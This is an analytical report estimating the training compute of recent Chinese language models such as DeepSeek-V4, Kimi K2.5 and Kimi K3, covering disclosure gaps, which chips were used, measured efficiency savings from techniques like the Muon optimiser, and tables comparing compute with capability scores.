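The missing compute figure for V4-Pro's post-training is a larger gap. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, each with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its own field. It then had the final model generate answers and adjusted its predictions towards those of the specialists, a method called on-policy distillation. For V3.2, DeepSeek stated that post-training exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training. If the share was also 10% for V4-Pro, post-training took about 1.0e24 FLOP, almost a third of V3's entire pre-training.

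V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, raises a new problem for the rule, because it has two counts of active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 8 billion for reading a prompt and 16 billion for writing an answer. The model has 40 layers, and most of the prompt's tokens skip most of the work in the upper 20. In pre-training, however, the model has to predict the next token at nearly every position in a text, which requires the upper layers as well. The larger count should therefore apply. With the 45 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports, the calculation is:

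6 × (16 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The smaller count, 8 billion active parameters, would give 2.2e24 FLOP, compared with 4.3e24 for the larger count, 16 billion. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash has a quarter of V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, which matches neither count. A quarter would be about 12 billion, the average of the two, and would give 3.2e24 FLOP. The true figure could also be somewhat below 4.3e24 because the training corpus includes images, whose tokens may need less computation since the model only has to predict text. A twofold difference in compute corresponds to less than three ECI points, so the ambiguity is tolerable here, but estimators can no longer use a model's stated active parameter count without checking how the model uses those parameters.

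Total parameter count is an even worse guide to training compute than before. Besides its 552 billion main parameters, V4.1-Flash has 196 billion in a sparsely accessed memory. These 196 billion add a lot to the model's size but presumably little to its training compute.

### Which chips trained V4

Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used for V4. Anyone checking V4's compute against its hardware would need to know this, and the type of chip also matters to governments that want to judge a developer's capacity from the chips it can buy.

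ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a newsletter article, says in one place that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips and in another that it "probably" did. The article also translates a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which attributes V4's delay partly to moving DeepSeek's training framework from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. According to 36Kr, DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, and an insider said the company was having to adapt to different chips at the time.

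Both accounts could be right. DeepSeek may have tried to train on Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia. ChinaTalk similarly writes that pressure on DeepSeek to prove the worth of Chinese chips probably led to a failed run that delayed V4 by months. But the translated passage doesn't say that DeepSeek gave up the move to Ascend, and nobody quoted in it names the chips used for the final run.

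DeepSeek's report describes a technique that lets chips exchange data while they calculate. DeepSeek tested it on Nvidia and Huawei chips and measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general use of a model, and up to 1.96 times for cases such as generating answers during reinforcement learning. This shows that DeepSeek had Huawei's Ascend chips and wrote software for them, but it is not evidence that V4's pre-training ran on them.

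Some less conspicuous details in *DeepSeek-V4* suggest that DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips. The paper explains how DeepSeek made training exactly repeatable so that engineers could trace the cause of a spike. For the step that calculates how to adjust the parameters, which happens only in training, DeepSeek gave each "SM" its own storage area. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the processing units on its chips, and it would be odd to write training software in these terms for a run on Huawei hardware. DeepSeek also built V4's training framework on the one it had developed for V3, which it trained on Nvidia H800s.

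The tech blogger Digital Life Kha'Zix, whom ChinaTalk also translates, reads the report similarly. He thinks that training still used Nvidia's ecosystem, but that several design choices make V4 easier to run on Chinese chips. These include a compact number format that several Chinese chips can adopt and a programming language that compiles to different hardware.

The evidence therefore suggests that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for pre-training, but does not show which chips or how many. DeepSeek could still have used Huawei's Ascend chips for part of the post-training, which consists largely of generating answers, a kind of workload it tested on Ascend. Training entirely on Huawei chips has the least support. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training of the V4 models on a Huawei Ascend cluster, but it dates from three months after the release and does not show what hardware DeepSeek used.

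### Kimi K2.5

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from early 2026, extends K2 to images as well as text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes joint pre-training on both. Epoch AI lists the model at 5.8e24 FLOP, which is almost exactly what the rule gives if Moonshot trained K2 on another 15 trillion tokens, the amount usually reported. With the 15.5 trillion tokens and 32 billion active parameters from *Kimi K2*, the total is:

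6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 + 15) × 10^12 ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Moonshot roughly doubled pre-training compute from K2 to K2.5 without making the model larger. Anyone who assumed from the version number that K2.5 was a light revision of K2 would underestimate its compute by about half. The usual slope predicts a gain of nearly three ECI points from the extra tokens.

The close match also means that Epoch AI's figure for K2.5 doesn't include post-training. For K2 Thinking, the same table appears to include about 1.2e24 FLOP for it. Adding the same amount to K2.5 would bring its total to about 7.0e24 FLOP. The two entries therefore don't seem comparable, and the 1.6e24 FLOP difference between them understates how much more compute K2.5 took. The correction is less than one ECI point, but the mismatch would distort any attempt to separate the effect of post-training from that of pre-training.

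### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion total parameters, in July 2026 without initially disclosing the number of active parameters. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the weights by 27 July and to give further training details in a technical report. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the active count as undisclosed and estimated it at 50 billion. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), later gave the count as 104 billion, more than twice that estimate.

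The estimate of 50 billion probably came from a simple proportion. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and 16/896 of 2.8 trillion is exactly 50 billion. This assumes that all the parameters belong to these experts, but every token also passes through the attention layers and, according to a summary of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, two larger shared experts. V4-Pro uses 6 of 384 experts, so the same method would give 25 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. For V4-Flash it would give under 7 billion instead of 13 billion. In all three cases the result is about half the true number, so an outsider who knows only the share of experts in use should treat it as a minimum.

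Anyone can count the active parameters from the released weights, but the number of training tokens can't be determined from them. The abstract, the summary just mentioned and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a fairly detailed commentary on the 47-page report, don't give a token count either. Each trillion tokens would add about 6.3e23 FLOP. The table shows the pre-training compute for three possible token counts, taken from other models.

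| Assumed tokens | With 50 billion active parameters | With 104 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for Kimi K2 | 4.7e24 | 9.7e24 |
| 30.5 trillion, as for Kimi K2.5 | 9.2e24 | 1.9e25 |
| 45 trillion, as for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.4e25 | 2.8e25 |

At launch, any estimate of K3's training compute from 4.7e24 to 2.8e25 FLOP was defensible. This sixfold range corresponds to about seven ECI points, as large as the gap between V3 and R1. The published active parameter count narrowed the range to a factor of three, or about four points. The middle row seems the most likely, because Moonshot had already used about 30 trillion tokens for K2.5 and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro. In that case, K3 took nearly as much compute as the 2.1e25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. The lowest row is close to the minimum, because Moonshot would have had little reason to train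 a much larger model on no more text than it used for K2.

K3's post-training was evidently substantial, but the available numbers aren't enough to estimate its compute in FLOP. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into a single model. During training and evaluation, it also created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines where the model can try out tasks. The sandbox count doesn't determine the compute used, because a sandbox may last seconds or hours and the number of tokens the model generates in each can vary just as widely.

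There is also no clear information about which chips Moonshot used to train Kimi K3, although it named the H800 as the training chip for K2. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the testing environment included Nvidia's H200 and chips from other makers, but this concerns where customers can run K3.

According to the same commentary, Moonshot justifies building such a large model by arguing that open-weight developers have made fast progress with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning but have barely increased pre-training. The company says the gap to the strongest closed models will widen unless they increase it. DeepSeek had made a similar concession about V3.2. Both companies are known for efficiency, but they treat more compute as necessary for catching up.

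### How disclosure has changed

The next table collects the 2026 figures. The compute column covers pre-training only.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion, including K2's | 5.9e24 (Epoch AI: 5.8e24) | The further 15 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 | No GPU-hours to check it against |
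| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5e24 | No GPU-hours to check it against |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Unknown | Probably 9.7e24 to 2.8e25 | Token count |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion, or 8 billion for prompts | 45 trillion | About 4.3e24 | Which active count to use |

Several other releases are missing because they have no usable figure. Epoch AI's table of models up to May 2026 gives no training compute for Zhipu's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, though Epoch AI had filled in most of the comparable entries for 2025. An empty entry can mean that Epoch AI hasn't made an estimate yet and doesn't prove that the developer withheld the inputs, so some of these gaps may close later.

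DeepSeek's record is the clearest evidence that developers are disclosing less about training compute. The company reported GPU-hours and a cost for V3 and R1, then only a rough minimum for V3.2's post-training, and it gave no hardware total in V4's training chapters. Its reports on architecture have become longer and more detailed over the same period.

If DeepSeek reported its training token counts honestly, the 9.7e24 FLOP calculated for V4-Pro is about as precise as the 3.3e24 FLOP for V3, but outsiders can't cross-check it as they could V3's figure.

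A move away from open weights would hurt compute estimates more. ChinaTalk describes V4's permissive licence as going against a recent trend among Chinese laboratories towards closed models. When a developer withholds the weights, outsiders also lose the parameter counts and can only guess at the training compute, as Epoch AI had to do for Qwen3-Max.

The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish parameter counts, token counts or GPU-hours for their leading models, so even a rough estimate of their compute requires guessing all three. Meta is an exception, having disclosed GPU-hours for Llama 3 405B, but that model was open-weight. DeepSeek and Moonshot still report more about their best models than the closed American laboratories do, though less than DeepSeek did in 2024. The compute of a Chinese model is therefore often better known than that of the American model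 it is compared with, and a claim that V4 or K3 needed some fraction of an American rival's compute depends mostly on the guess about the rival.

### Why developers report less

None of these Chinese developers appears to have explained why it omits hardware totals. Yang Zhilin's remark about the research and experiments behind K2 Thinking comes closest. That work is a fair reason not to publish a single price, but it doesn't explain omitting the GPU-hours of the final run, which a developer can easily record.

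Competition probably explains most of the secrecy about training compute for closed models, but it is a weaker explanation for V4 and K3. DeepSeek published V4's training settings and some of its software, and Yicai reports that Moonshot released three of K3's core training technologies along with the weights. These would help a rival far more than a total of GPU-hours would. A token count is perhaps more sensitive than that total, because it reveals how much usable data a developer has gathered, but DeepSeek publishes its token count too.

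Chip controls offer a stronger motive for not disclosing training compute. ChinaTalk writes that other Chinese laboratories have relied on smuggled chips and on Nvidia chips rented abroad. A company that had obtained chips in breach of American export rules would expose itself and its suppliers by listing them, and even a company with legal chips might not want to show the US government how well the restrictions were working. DeepSeek has a further reason to keep quiet if ChinaTalk is right that it was under pressure to demonstrate Chinese hardware but trained on Nvidia's anyway. These motives are inferences from the companies' circumstances. The shortage of compute is better documented. 36Kr's sources say that DeepSeek postponed training a model that could generate images and other media because it was short of computing power and cash, and that it began seeking outside investment in April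 2026 partly to train larger models.

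## Controlled experiments on the efficiency techniques

In an ablation, a developer trains a model with and without one change and holds everything else fixed. Finished models such as V3 and Kimi K2 differ in architecture, data and post-training all at once, so only ablations can trace a saving to a particular technique. The largest saving in pre-training compute that these developers have reported for a single technique is just under twofold. Several of their best-known efficiency figures are for savings in running a finished model rather than in training it.

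### From a lower loss to a compute saving

Developers usually judge pre-training by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Better techniques and more training compute both lower the loss, so developers can express a technique's benefit as the extra compute that would lower it by the same amount.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a clear recipe for this. The Beam developers train a series of baseline models of increasing size, with the same number of tokens per active parameter, and fit a curve to the results:

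L = a × C^b + c

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute rises. The developers then train a model with the change and use the curve to find how much compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss. They divide that amount by the compute used to train the changed model to get the saving. They keep a change only if it saves compute reliably across the different sizes and doesn't hurt stability or test results.

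Moonshot's experiments on attention residuals, which it later used in Kimi K3, show how sensitive this calculation is. In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers see only the total. Attention residuals let a layer choose how much to take from the earlier outputs. Moonshot compared the two designs at five model sizes. *Attention Residuals*, a blog article on the work, gives the fitted curves as L = 1.891 × C^−0.057 for the baseline and L = 1.865 × C^−0.057 for the full version. To match the full version, the baseline would need more compute by a factor of:

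(1.891 / 1.865)^(1 / 0.057) ≈ 1.27

The loss is only 1.4% lower, but achieving the same reduction by scaling alone would take 27% more compute, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. For the same reason, an error of half a percent in the loss would change the compute estimate by about 9%.

K3 uses a less resource-intensive version, in which layers draw on blocks of earlier layers. The article reports a 1.25-fold saving and a training overhead of under 4%. If the saving doesn't already account for the overhead, the net saving is about 1.2-fold.

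### Sparsity and the Muon optimiser

For Kimi K2, Moonshot tested how the total number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model affects its loss. Each token always used eight experts plus one shared expert, so the compute per token stayed the same as the total grew. Models with higher sparsity, which Moonshot defines as the total number of experts divided by the number active for each token, had a lower loss, presumably because they had more parameters in which to store what they learned.

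*Kimi K2* reports that a model with a sparsity of 8 needed 1.69 times as much compute as one with a sparsity of 48 to reach a loss of 1.5. The factor was 1.39 for a sparsity of 16 and 1.15 for 32. K2 uses eight of its 384 experts, a sparsity of 48, and DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of its 256, a sparsity of 32. The figure for K2 against V3 is therefore 1.15, and the often-quoted 1.69 compares K2 with a much less sparse model. At nine ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, a 1.15-fold saving corresponds to about half a point.

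The other main change in K2 was the use of the Muon optimiser instead of AdamW, the usual choice. AdamW scales the adjustment to each parameter separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at a time and evens out the adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it.

Moonshot had tested Muon earlier, in work that also produced the model Moonlight. According to a summary in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Muon reached AdamW's final loss with about 52% of the compute at the scale of billions of parameters, a 1.9-fold saving. Moonlight had 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens (*MuonAll*, 2025), which comes to 1.0e23 FLOP, or about a thirtieth of the compute used to pre-train K2.

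Other estimates of Muon's advantage differ widely. *Muon* (2025), a separate paper named after the optimiser, agrees with Moonshot, reporting that Muon needs 48–52% of AdamW's compute. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs only 10–15% fewer tokens, a 1.1- to 1.2-fold saving. Part of the difference may come from the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment, since both papers found that it affects Muon's advantage. The teams may also have tuned AdamW with different amounts of care, and poor tuning would exaggerate Muon's advantage.

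A saving at small scale is also useless if the technique fails in a large run, as Muon nearly did. In Moonshot's trial with 9 billion active parameters, training became unstable because some of the scores that determine how strongly one token attends to another rose above 1,000. Moonshot addressed this by shrinking the responsible parameters whenever a score exceeded 100. In K2's full run, the scores reached that limit early and settled into a normal range after about 30% of the training steps.

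K2's sparsity and Muon optimiser together should have made its training 1.3 to 2.2 times as compute-efficient as V3's, depending on which estimate of Muon's savings is right. A 2.2-fold gain would correspond to about three ECI points.

Moonshot also tested whether rewriting its training texts would help K2 learn more from them. It had a language model rephrase encyclopaedia articles in varied styles, then checked that the new versions kept the meaning. It then trained an early version of K2 in two ways, with ten passes over the original articles or a single pass over ten rephrasings. The model scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, with the originals and 28.9% with the rephrasings. This gain can't be converted into a compute saving without a curve that relates SimpleQA scores to compute. The result also applies to only part of the training data, and Moonshot rephrased each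 large collection at most twice for K2's actual training run.

### Cheaper post-training

MiniMax designed its reinforcement-learning algorithm, CISPO, to keep learning from rare words that earlier algorithms dropped. Reinforcement learning generates a batch of answers from a model and then updates the model several times on that batch. Earlier algorithms limit these updates by ignoring any token whose probability has already changed too much. MiniMax found that this removed words such as "However" and "Wait", which are rare but often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. CISPO keeps every token and caps the weight it gives to each.

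MiniMax compared CISPO with DAPO, a competing reinforcement learning algorithm, by training the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the same mathematics problems. *MiniMax-M1* reports that CISPO matched DAPO's performance on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, in half the training steps. The comparison is controlled, but it covers only one model and one small test. If the result carries over to M1 and the steps cost the same, using DAPO would have doubled the $534,700 cost of M1's reinforcement learning. Most of M1's compute went into pre-training, though, so the effect on the total would have been modest.

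Alibaba reported a larger compute saving for its small Qwen3 models. It trained them to match the token probabilities of a larger Qwen3 model, which provides far more information per answer than reinforcement learning, where each answer is marked right or wrong. According to the Qwen3 report, this method took 1,800 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920. The model trained by imitation also scored higher on AIME 2024, with 74.4% compared with 67.6%.

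This tenfold saving excludes the compute used to train the larger model. The technique helps a developer that wants a family of models, but it can't explain the efficiency of the flagship, which has no larger model in the family to learn from (though it could learn from a rival's model). The result suggests that compute-based estimates will be least reliable for small models, because learning from a larger model can give a small one abilities that its own training compute alone would not produce.

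### Savings in use

A model can take more compute to train than its predecessor but less to run, and V4-Pro is the clearest case. It needs only 27% of the computation that V3.2 does to generate one token with a million tokens of context, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. But its pre-training took about three times as much compute as V3's, partly because it has a third more active parameters.

The saving comes from reducing the computation used for attention. V3.2 already limited each token to attending to 2,048 earlier tokens. V4 reduces the work further by first merging the stored information for neighbouring tokens into single entries. Some layers then attend only to the most relevant entries, while others merge much larger groups of tokens and attend to all the resulting entries. The 27% figure also depends on DeepSeek's choice to count operations in FP8 equivalents, which gives less weight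 to operations in more compact number formats.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* mostly continues in this direction. Most prompt tokens skip much of the model's upper half, which nearly halves the computation for reading a prompt, and DeepSeek reports performance comparable to the baseline. The model also stores about a quarter as much information per token in fast memory as V4-Flash does. These savings matter for agents, which repeatedly read long prompts, but they don't show how much compute DeepSeek needed to train the model.

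MiniMax's lightning attention also reduces the computation needed for attention. It uses a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. M1 uses lightning attention in seven of every eight layers, and MiniMax calculates that it needs about 25% of R1's computation to generate 100,000 tokens. This is a theoretical comparison between two different models, so it isn't an ablation. On short texts, where attention takes little computation, M1 should need about 24% more computation than R1 because it has more active parameters.

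Moonshot uses a similar mixture in K3, with three layers of its own linear attention for each layer of full attention. *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's report on the method, claims in its abstract that the method outperforms full attention "under fair comparisons". If that holds at K3's scale, K3 can process long texts with less compute without losing quality.

Moonshot gave up a little training efficiency in K2 to reduce the computation needed to run the model. Doubling the number of attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, lowered the loss by 0.5% to 1.2% for the same number of training tokens. Based on the exponent from the attention-residual experiments, this is equivalent to using 9% to 24% more training compute, before subtracting the compute the extra heads would use. But doubling the heads would have raised the computation for a 128,000-token text by 83%, so Moonshot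 kept the smaller number.

Techniques that reduce the compute needed to generate text also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate huge numbers of long answers during that part of training. MiniMax gives this as a reason for M1's low training cost. Sparse attention can also reduce pre-training compute if the training texts are long. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start on sequences of 64,000 tokens. Estimates from the 6 × N × D rule don't account for such savings.

 

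Prices are an even weaker guide to training compute. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens for K3, but only $0.30 if the tokens are cached, meaning its servers still hold the results of processing them earlier. According to the launch post, *Kimi K3*, more than 90% of input tokens in coding work are cached. Caching alone therefore cuts the average input price about fivefold, to about $0.57 or less per million tokens.

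### Multiplying the savings

The table combines the quantified pre-training savings. The cautious column compares K2's sparsity with V3's and uses the lowest estimate for Muon. The generous column compares K2's sparsity with a sparsity of 8 and uses Moonshot's figure for Muon.

| Technique | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Higher sparsity | 1.15 | 1.69 |
| Muon instead of AdamW | 1.11 | 1.92 |
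| Attention residuals | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Product | 1.5 | 4.1 |

Even the generous product is well short of ten. It also can't explain V3's original advantage over Llama 3.1-405B, because V3 had neither Muon nor attention residuals. Only part of the sparsity saving in the table applies to V3. Going from a sparsity of 8 to 32 cuts compute about 1.5-fold (1.69 / 1.15). V3 also gained from being a mixture-of-experts model, since Llama 3.1-405B is dense. That gain could be large, but Moonshot's trials don't measure it because they started at a sparsity of 8. Better data and Llama's poor performance for its compute probably explain some of the rest.

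Moonshot claims a larger improvement for K3, about 2.5-fold in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3*, credits this jointly to the new attention, attention residuals, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. If attention residuals contribute 1.25-fold, the other changes together must contribute a factor of two. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes attention residuals as the one new component that isn't an efficiency tweak. He seems to mean efficiency in running the model, since attention residuals are the component with a measured saving in training.

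Taken at face value, Moonshot's figure of a 2.5-fold gain for K3 over K2, which came out a year earlier, is slightly below the conservative estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year. Multiplying it by the 2.2-fold upper estimate for K2 over V3 gives a 5.5-fold gain in just under 19 months, which is also about threefold a year. By the developers' own figures, progress was therefore roughly what a compute-based estimate already allows for if it takes release dates into account.

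These products are rough and could be too high or too low. Moonshot ran its sparsity trials at about 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, thousands of times less than K2's pre-training, and a saving can shrink or grow as compute increases by that much. The fitted exponent for K3's version of attention residuals is −0.058, against −0.057 for the baseline, which implies that the saving grows by 4% with each tenfold increase in compute. Because both exponents are rounded, the true growth could be anything from zero to 8%. After a thousandfold increase, the 1.25-fold saving could be unchanged or as large as 1.6-fold.

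Multiplying the gains is also valid only if the techniques don't overlap. If two of them correct the same weakness, the second has less left to correct. Moonshot avoided part of this problem by measuring the effect of sparsity with Muon already in use, but nobody has published a test of all three techniques together. Developers also choose which experiments to publish, and a team that tries many changes and keeps those with the best results will tend to keep some that did well by chance. Outsiders have checked Muon more than the other two techniques, and their estimates of the compute it saves range from a tenth to a half.

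However, the table leaves out most improvements in data, which may matter as much as architecture. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's base model is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and 5–10% better on held-out tests. V4.1-Flash used less than half as much pre-training compute. DeepSeek attributes the result partly to better training data. The comparison rests on DeepSeek's own tests, and it can't show how much the data contributed because the two models differ in almost every other way.

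A technique that saves compute also explains a gap between two developers only if just one of them uses it. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their methods, and anyone can adopt Muon. The closed American laboratories may already use these techniques or better ones. If they do, none of the savings in the table would give a Chinese model an advantage over theirs.

### What the experiments cost

Developers can find techniques like these with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for the AdamW optimizer took 1.8e19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of V3's pre-training compute. Those for the transformer, the architecture behind all of these models, took 4e19 FLOP.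 Those for FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention, took 6.2e20 FLOP, about as much as Moonshot's sparsity trials.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so a developer can check them without training a whole model, although the check may need many chips. Such techniques reduce GPU-hours and cost but leave the FLOP count unchanged, so they can make a model cheaper without making it more capable than a compute-based estimate predicts.

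Barnett also asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. A limit of eight H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, would also have ruled out about half. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because they already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

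The catalogue probably understates the compute needed to develop each innovation by a good deal. It leaves out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each innovation, and most later work to check that it holds up at scale. Moonshot's problem with Muon, which appeared only in a much larger trial, shows why those later checks matter. Barnett also covers only pre-training, and he didn't estimate how much compute each innovation saved, so the catalogue can't show whether the innovations that took little compute to develop were also the valuable ones.

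The experiments are also using more compute. Barnett found that the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed negligible compute. If that continues, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, almost a third of the compute used to pre-train V3. A shortage of chips would then limit a developer's ability to discover new efficiency techniques as well as the size of its final training runs.

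## Capability set against compute, release by release

Since DeepSeek-R1, the best Chinese models have scored about as high as their compute and release dates would predict, if the prediction starts from R1 and assumes that training becomes six times as efficient each year. If the prediction starts from GPT-4 instead, it is too low for every Chinese release with a score, but also for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5. Several Chinese releases, including Alibaba's largest, did worse than R1 for their compute.

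### Compute and ECI in one edition

The table below uses data Epoch AI published in May 2026, the same data used in the earlier table of models from around January 2025. The Chinese models come first, then six American ones. A dash means the data has no score.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 3.5e24 | Confident | 139.9 | 137.4–145.2 |
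| DeepSeek-V3, March version | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.3e24 | Confident | 137.2 | 134.7–142.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 4.8e24 | Likely | 139.7 | 136.0–145.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0e24 | Confident | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | June 2025 | 4.3e24 | Likely | — | — |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 3.0e24 | Confident | 140.6 | 137.2–147.3 |
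| Qwen3-235B, July Instruct version | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8e24 | Likely | 139.1 | 136.0–144.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, July Thinking version | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8e24 | Likely | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | July 2025 | 4.4e24 | Confident | — | — |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 3.6e24 | Confident | 138.9 | 136.1–150.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5e25 | Speculative | 144.9 | 139.8–159.4 |
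| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | September 2025 | 4.2e24 | Confident | 145.2 | 141.8–151.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu | September 2025 | 4.4e24 | Likely | 141.4 | 133.0–147.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2e24 | Likely | 145.6 | 142.4–152.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2e24 | Likely | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | December 2025 | 4.4e24 | Likely | 144.6 | 141.6–150.5 |
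| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8e24 | Likely | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7e24 | Likely | — | — |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 2.5e24 | Likely | — | — |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3e25 | Likely | 142.0 | 139.5–148.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 3.8e26 | Likely | 137.7 | 135.1–142.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 2.2e24 | Likely | 133.1 | 129.7–138.9 |
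| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | Speculative | 147.4 | 144.4–154.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9e24 | Confident | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | Speculative | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |

MiniMax-M1, GLM-4.5 and the two V4 models have compute figures but no scores, so the tests can't be run on them. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came out after this edition.

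The compute column lists GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 at the same 4.4e24 FLOP as GLM-4.5, and the July versions of Qwen3 at the same 4.8e24 FLOP as the April version. These figures match the pre-training compute of the original models, so they apparently leave out any compute used for further training. Models with the same listed compute may therefore have used different amounts.

Scores from other editions would change some verdicts. In the October 2025 edition, Epoch AI scored Kimi K2 at 134.8 and the original DeepSeek-V3 at 132.3, a lead of 2.5 points for K2. By May 2026, K2 had risen to 140.6 and V3 to only 133.1, which tripled the lead to 7.5 points although neither model had changed. The October edition also scored each reasoning setting separately. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 136.2 without reasoning and 139.1 with the largest allowance of reasoning tokens, while the May edition gives 142.0 for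 every setting.

### Applying the three tests

Every Chinese release in the table scores higher than the 2024 models trained with similar compute, so the undated test needs a harder standard to be informative. It compares each release with the best earlier model trained with at most 20% more compute.

The dated test requires a starting model, a yearly rate of progress g and the usual slope of nine ECI points per tenfold increase in compute:

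predicted score = starting score + 9 × log10(compute / starting compute) + 9 × log10(g) × years

At sixfold yearly progress, the last term adds 7.0 points a year, and at threefold progress it adds 4.3. Kimi K2 Thinking came out 0.79 years after R1 and used 1.2 times as much compute, so the prediction from R1 at sixfold progress is:

139.86 + 0.71 + 5.56 ≈ 146.1

K2 Thinking scored 145.6, half a point less. Starting from GPT-4, which came out 2.65 years before K2 Thinking and used five times as much compute, the prediction is:

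125.96 − 6.29 + 18.56 ≈ 138.2

K2 Thinking beat this by 7.4 points. A model that beats the prediction from GPT-4 exceeds what an estimator would have expected before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and one that also beats the prediction from R1 exceeds what the estimator would expect after learning from R1.

The next table shows how many points each model scored above or below the standard. The same-compute comparison uses models released within a few months of each other whose compute differs by no more than a factor of about two.

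| Release | Undated test | Dated test from GPT-4, sixfold | Dated test from R1, sixfold | Dated test from R1, threefold | Same-compute comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, April | −0.1 | +4.6 | −3.3 | −2.5 | Behind R1's May version, well ahead of Llama 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May | +2.3 | +7.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 | Slightly ahead of Qwen3 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.7 | +5.9 | −2.0 | −0.7 | Level with gpt-oss-120b on 40% less compute |
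| Qwen3-235B, July Thinking | +3.6 | +9.1 | +1.1 | +2.5 | Five points ahead of gpt-oss-120b |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −3.3 | +2.7 | −5.2 | −3.6 | Behind Qwen3, slightly behind gpt-oss-120b |
| Qwen3-Max | −0.9 | +2.6 | −5.3 | −3.5 | No comparable model |
| GLM-4.6 | −4.4 | +3.7 | −4.2 | −2.3 | Behind DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −0.2 | +7.4 | −0.5 | +1.6 | Level with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
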